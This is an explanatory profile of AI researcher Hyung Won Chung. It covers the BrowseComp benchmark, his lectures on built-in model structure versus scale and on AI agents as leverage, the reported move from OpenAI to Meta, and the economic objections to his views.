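SimpleQA is a poor test for such an agent, because many of its answers are on Wikipedia. Wei, Chung and eight others therefore wrote BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions written by human trainers on subjects from entertainment to geography. The trainers checked that existing models, including ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of Deep Research, could not solve them. Because of this selection, a low score does not imply that an agent fails at ordinary research. The test is also expensive to run, since each question can require a long search, so *Improving and Evaluating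 Open Deep Research Agents* uses a subset of 120 questions that university laboratories can better afford.

Chung then worked on coding agents, which follow the same loop as Deep Research but edit files and run programs instead of searching the web. According to Chung's website, Chung led the training of Codex mini, a small model for this work. This would be Chung's clearest leadership role at OpenAI, but the website is the only evidence for it and gives no details of the training.

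### The lectures on structure and scale

In 2024 Chung presented a general view of AI research in lectures at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. Wei mentions giving a Stanford lecture with Chung and dates a talk in CS25, Stanford's seminar on Transformers, to April. The Pennsylvania lecture was probably that autumn, since its announcement mentions Chung's work on o1 and Wei spoke to the same course in November.

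Chung argues in the abstract of Turing's *Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer* that AI changes too quickly for anyone to keep up with every development, so researchers should study what drives the change. Chung identifies the driver as the exponentially falling cost of computing power, which lets researchers scale up their models.

Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), a machine-written summary of the recorded lecture, gives the rest of the argument. Chung uses "structure" to mean the assumptions about a problem that researchers build into their models. When computing power is scarce, structure helps because the model has less to learn from data. With more computing power and data, structure prevents the model from learning something better than those assumptions. The right amount of structure therefore depends on the computing power available, and researchers should remove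 old structure as computing gets cheaper. Chung thinks they rarely do, because the field gives them little incentive.

The argument is close to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that search and learning, general methods that exploit more computing power, had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise, for example in chess and Go. Chung puts more emphasis on timing. He argues that adding structure can be the right decision now, as long as researchers remember to remove it later.

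Chung's main example is the encoder-decoder Transformer, the original design, which has more structure than the decoder-only form behind most chatbots. The lecture compares them on four points:

| | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters for input and output | Separate | Shared |
| How the output draws on the input | A separate mechanism, called cross-attention | The same attention that connects the output's own words |
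| Which version of the input the output uses | The encoder's final layer | The matching layer |
| Attention within the input | In both directions | Only to earlier text |

Separate parameters suit translation, the Transformer's original task, because the input and output are in different languages. They make less sense in a chat, where both sides are the same kind of text and each answer becomes part of the next input. Using only the encoder's final layer assumes that this layer contains all the information needed to produce the output. That assumption becomes riskier as models get deeper and their layers represent different kinds of information.

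Attention in both directions adds computation each time a conversation grows. Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long and the user adds 50. An encoder has to process all 1,050, because the new tokens can change how it represents the earlier ones. In a decoder-only model, earlier tokens never draw on later ones, so the model can store its earlier results and process only the new 50. According to Recall, Chung thinks attention in both directions is probably unnecessary at large scale.

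There is some evidence that the extra structure helps under particular conditions. With a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, scored 52.4 on MMLU, while the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, a decoder-only model, scored 49.3. Most Flan tasks had short answers that were quite unlike their inputs, and Chung expects separate parameters to be useful in such cases. But the two models were also pretrained differently, so the design may not explain the result.

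In 2025 Google released encoder-decoder versions of its Gemma models, which is evidence against the stronger claim that the older design is obsolete. But Gemma models are small, and Chung's argument is about what happens as computing power grows. A better test would be to train both designs at the largest scale, with the same data and computing power. If the encoder-decoder model still did better on long conversations, Chung's example would not support his argument.

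A programming result from OpenAI illustrates the general argument on a small scale. A version of o1 with extra training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI designed a procedure for choosing the 50 most promising candidates from many, which scored 213 points, compared with 156 for random choices. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 without the procedure, above the gold medal threshold. The procedure was therefore unnecessary with enough submissions, but the contest limits them, as real problems often do.

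It is harder to know which structure to remove, and when. Attention is itself a built-in structure, and models still use it after an enormous increase in computing power. Chung explains why an assumption may eventually become a limitation, but he gives no way to predict when it will, so researchers still have to find out by experiment.

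## The move to Meta in July 2025 and what is known since

In mid-July 2025, *Wired* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chung and Wei were both leaving OpenAI for Meta's new lab, which aims to build "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The two had left Google together less than two and a half years earlier.

The evidence of a move to Meta was better for Wei than for Chung. Geek News Central's *Zuckerberg isn't done stealing OpenAI's crown jewels* (2025) reports that *Wired* had two sources for Wei's move, while TechCrunch said only that Chung "may also join". OODA Loop's *Meta reportedly scores two more high-profile OpenAI researchers* adds that both researchers' OpenAI Slack profiles were inactive. That is good evidence that they had left OpenAI, but not of where they were going. Sherwood News nevertheless presented both moves as settled.

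By 16 July neither had publicly confirmed the news. Wei had hinted at it in a post on X that drew a life lesson from reinforcement learning: "beating the teacher requires walking your own path".

Their reported destination, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was about two weeks old. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it on 30 June and put all of the company's AI projects under it (Fortune, 2025). He appointed Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that labels training data, in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake. In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, as the lab's chief scientist. By then more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months (Fortune, 2025). Zhao was also one of the 21 Foundational Contributors to o1, so if the reports about Chung and Wei were right, Meta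 had recruited at least three of the 21.

Press coverage of these moves was largely about money. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million and had failed to hire them, but four OpenAI researchers had since accepted jobs there, according to Fortune (2025). Sherwood News mentions a reported $200 million package for Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple. Google and Meta have offered researchers stock that they can turn into cash unusually quickly, sometimes within months, according to Fortune (2026). None of these figures is about Chung, whose terms are unknown.

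AI researchers often move between rival labs. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), the leading AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers, invest in one another and buy one another's services. The article's main example is Lilian Weng, who left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and was reported days later to be returning to OpenAI.

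### A lecture on AI as leverage

Within hours of the first reports, Chung posted a link on X to a lecture about AI as a form of leverage. The post's ID number encodes its time, 05:30 UTC on 16 July. Chung had given the lecture at Cornell more than two months earlier, while still at OpenAI. *Cornell AI History Lecture*, a set of notes on the talk, dates it to 2 May 2025. Chung spoke remotely, according to Fighter's World in *Why AI Is the Ultimate Leverage for Individuals*.

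Chung defines leverage as a mechanism that turns little or no extra input into much more output. With a physical lever, for example, a longer arm lets the same push lift three times the weight. Chung thinks people who want to achieve more should look for ways to get more from the same effort. They usually think first of working harder, which soon reaches a limit.

The lecture takes three older forms of leverage from the investor Naval Ravikant and adds AI agents as a new one:

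| Form of leverage | Chung's example | Whose permission it requires | How to get more of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | Hiring thousands of people to build a pyramid | The workers' | Hire more people |
| Capital | Borrowing most of the price of a property | The lender's | Borrow more |
| Code and media | An app, or a lecture on YouTube | Nobody's | Copy it at almost no cost |
| AI agents | Ten agents working together | Nobody's | Copy the software |

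In the property example, a buyer has $200,000 and borrows $800,000 to buy a property for $1 million. If its value doubles, the buyer can repay the loan and keep $1.2 million before interest, six times the original stake. Without a loan, the stake would only have doubled. Chung does not go into the reverse case, in which a 20% fall in the property's value would wipe out the buyer's whole stake.

Chung argues that a new form of leverage is most valuable when a technology has just made it possible, because competitors soon copy anything that works. It is harder to build a company on software alone than it was 20 years ago, and harder to grow a new YouTube channel than it was ten years ago. He finds agents interesting partly because they are new. They do work for their user, as employees would, but can be copied like software. In May 2025 Chung thought Deep Research was the best agent available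 and expected agents to become the main source of new wealth.

Copying an agent differs from copying an app because each copy needs computing power for as long as it works, and somebody has to check the results. Suppose an agent does a job that would take a person five hours, and checking the result takes that person one hour. With enough agents, the person can approve five hours' worth of work every hour, but adding more copies achieves nothing unless checking also gets faster. Chung doesn't discuss checking in the lecture, though it matters a great deal for models that state wrong answers with confidence, a weakness he had helped measure with SimpleQA.

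Chung expects agents to make small teams more common. Adding a person to a group of 100 rarely raises its output by 1%, and can even lower it, because people have to coordinate and sometimes don't get along. A few people with good agents avoid much of this overhead. Chung points to companies with 10 or 20 employees and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which were still uncommon but would have been hard to imagine a decade earlier.

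AI also gives individuals leverage when they learn. Chung's example is someone who wants to understand one concept in distributed systems, the study of how groups of computers work together. Before chatbots, that person might have found an encyclopedia article too difficult and then had to work through part of a textbook just to learn the terminology. A chatbot can start from what the person already knows and explain only what is missing. Chung spends hours at weekends using ChatGPT this way.

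A less welcome consequence is that people who don't use AI fall behind those who do, even if their own abilities stay the same. Chung argues that a skill's market value depends on how scarce it is, not how impressive it is. Human eyesight is sophisticated and hard to reproduce with a computer, but it gives nobody an advantage because almost everyone has it. As knowledge becomes easier to acquire, he expects curiosity to become the scarce quality, because learning something new is still uncomfortable.

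### What follows for research

Chung considers scientific progress the most important use of AI, because new knowledge creates resources that did not exist before. Oil, for example, was just a sticky liquid until people learned how to get useful work from burning it.

The lecture's case for using AI in science starts from the premise that science keeps getting more complicated while human intelligence stays about the same. Early scientists had many relatively easy discoveries available to them, whereas making an advanced computer chip today is far beyond any one person. Scientists have responded by specialising, but specialists in different fields often don't know what the others could offer them.

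Chung thinks AI can help in two ways, and the first is to connect what specialists already know. In the lecture, he compares human knowledge to a shape with many sharp spikes, each representing a specialism. He compares AI to the shape's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses it, like a rubber band stretched around the tips of the spikes. The space between the spikes stands for combinations of existing knowledge that nobody has tried. Chung suspects that there are many useful ones, an idea he got from using Deep Research after helping to build it.

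The second way is for AI to produce its own ideas, which would extend the shape beyond the existing spikes. In May 2025 Chung had heard only vague anecdotes of this, such as scientists using OpenAI's o3 as a brainstorming partner, but he expected the ability to emerge in later models. It has since emerged, at least in mathematics. In the longer term, Chung hopes for a research engine that never stops, with many agents working alongside people.

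A useful combination of known results shows that AI can overcome the barriers between specialists, but not that it can remove the limit Chung attributes to human intelligence. To show that, models would have to solve problems that specialists could not solve even with good access to one another's work.

### Who would gain from the new leverage?

Chung presents agents as a way for individuals to produce more without hiring people or asking permission. But the lecture's own argument about scarcity implies that if agents can do a job and anyone can copy them, the ability to do that job becomes as common as eyesight and may earn as little. The computing power that runs the agents would still be scarce, and buying it takes capital.

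*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), works out a long-run version of this problem by modelling an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer could do an hour of an accountant's work for $5, for example, an employer would have little reason to pay an accountant much more than that. Wages could still be high if computing power were expensive, but they would no longer depend on how useful the work was.

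The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds a political concern that goes beyond differences in income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.) Once factories and data centres matter more to the economy than workers do, people lose the influence they had from being able to withhold their labour. Governments and companies have less reason to look after them, and those who already hold power become harder to displace.

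Neither work is a response to Chung, and he does not address this objection directly. The closest he comes in the lecture is to argue that competition erodes the returns from any form of leverage. If many companies sold similar agents and computing power, none could charge much more than its costs, and customers would get most of the benefit. But competition would also erode the returns of the individuals and small teams Chung expects to prosper. It would do little for workers whose labour was no longer needed, and nothing for them if a few companies controlled the supply of computing power.

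As Chung says, a curious person with good agents can achieve more than before, as long as agents still need someone to choose the problem and judge the result. Restrepo's model describes what happens once agents no longer need this. Chung also hopes for AI that surpasses human scientists, which suggests that the need for people may not last, at least in research.

### Since the move

The latest evidence on Chung's employer is weak and contradictory. In January 2026, Chung's website still listed OpenAI as the employer and coding agents as the current focus. In May 2026, IQ.wiki's page on Chung described Chung as an AI research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs who had joined in July 2025.

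The website is probably out of date. The most recent paper it lists is BrowseComp, from Chung's time at OpenAI, and nothing on it is clearly later than the reported departure. Together with the inactive Slack profile and the press reports, this makes it likely that Chung went to Meta. It is not clear whether Chung was still there in late 2026. Meta's lab has since released models under the name Muse, but it is also unknown whether Chung worked on them.

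Chung's views on AI safety are also hard to establish. In the Cornell lecture, Chung urges people to take the scale of the coming change more seriously, and compares AI's progress to a flower opening too slowly for anyone to notice. But Chung is talking about how much people could gain, and doesn't discuss AI safety or how governments should regulate AI. *Cornell AI History Lecture* mentions "risks" at the end of its summary, but the word does not appear in the transcript of Chung's closing remarks.

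Chung's website has no statement on safety, risk or governance either, but it lists the Deliberative Alignment paper and the system cards for GPT-4o and o1, documents in which OpenAI describes a model's abilities and the safety tests it ran. All three are collective works, and the system cards have very long author lists.
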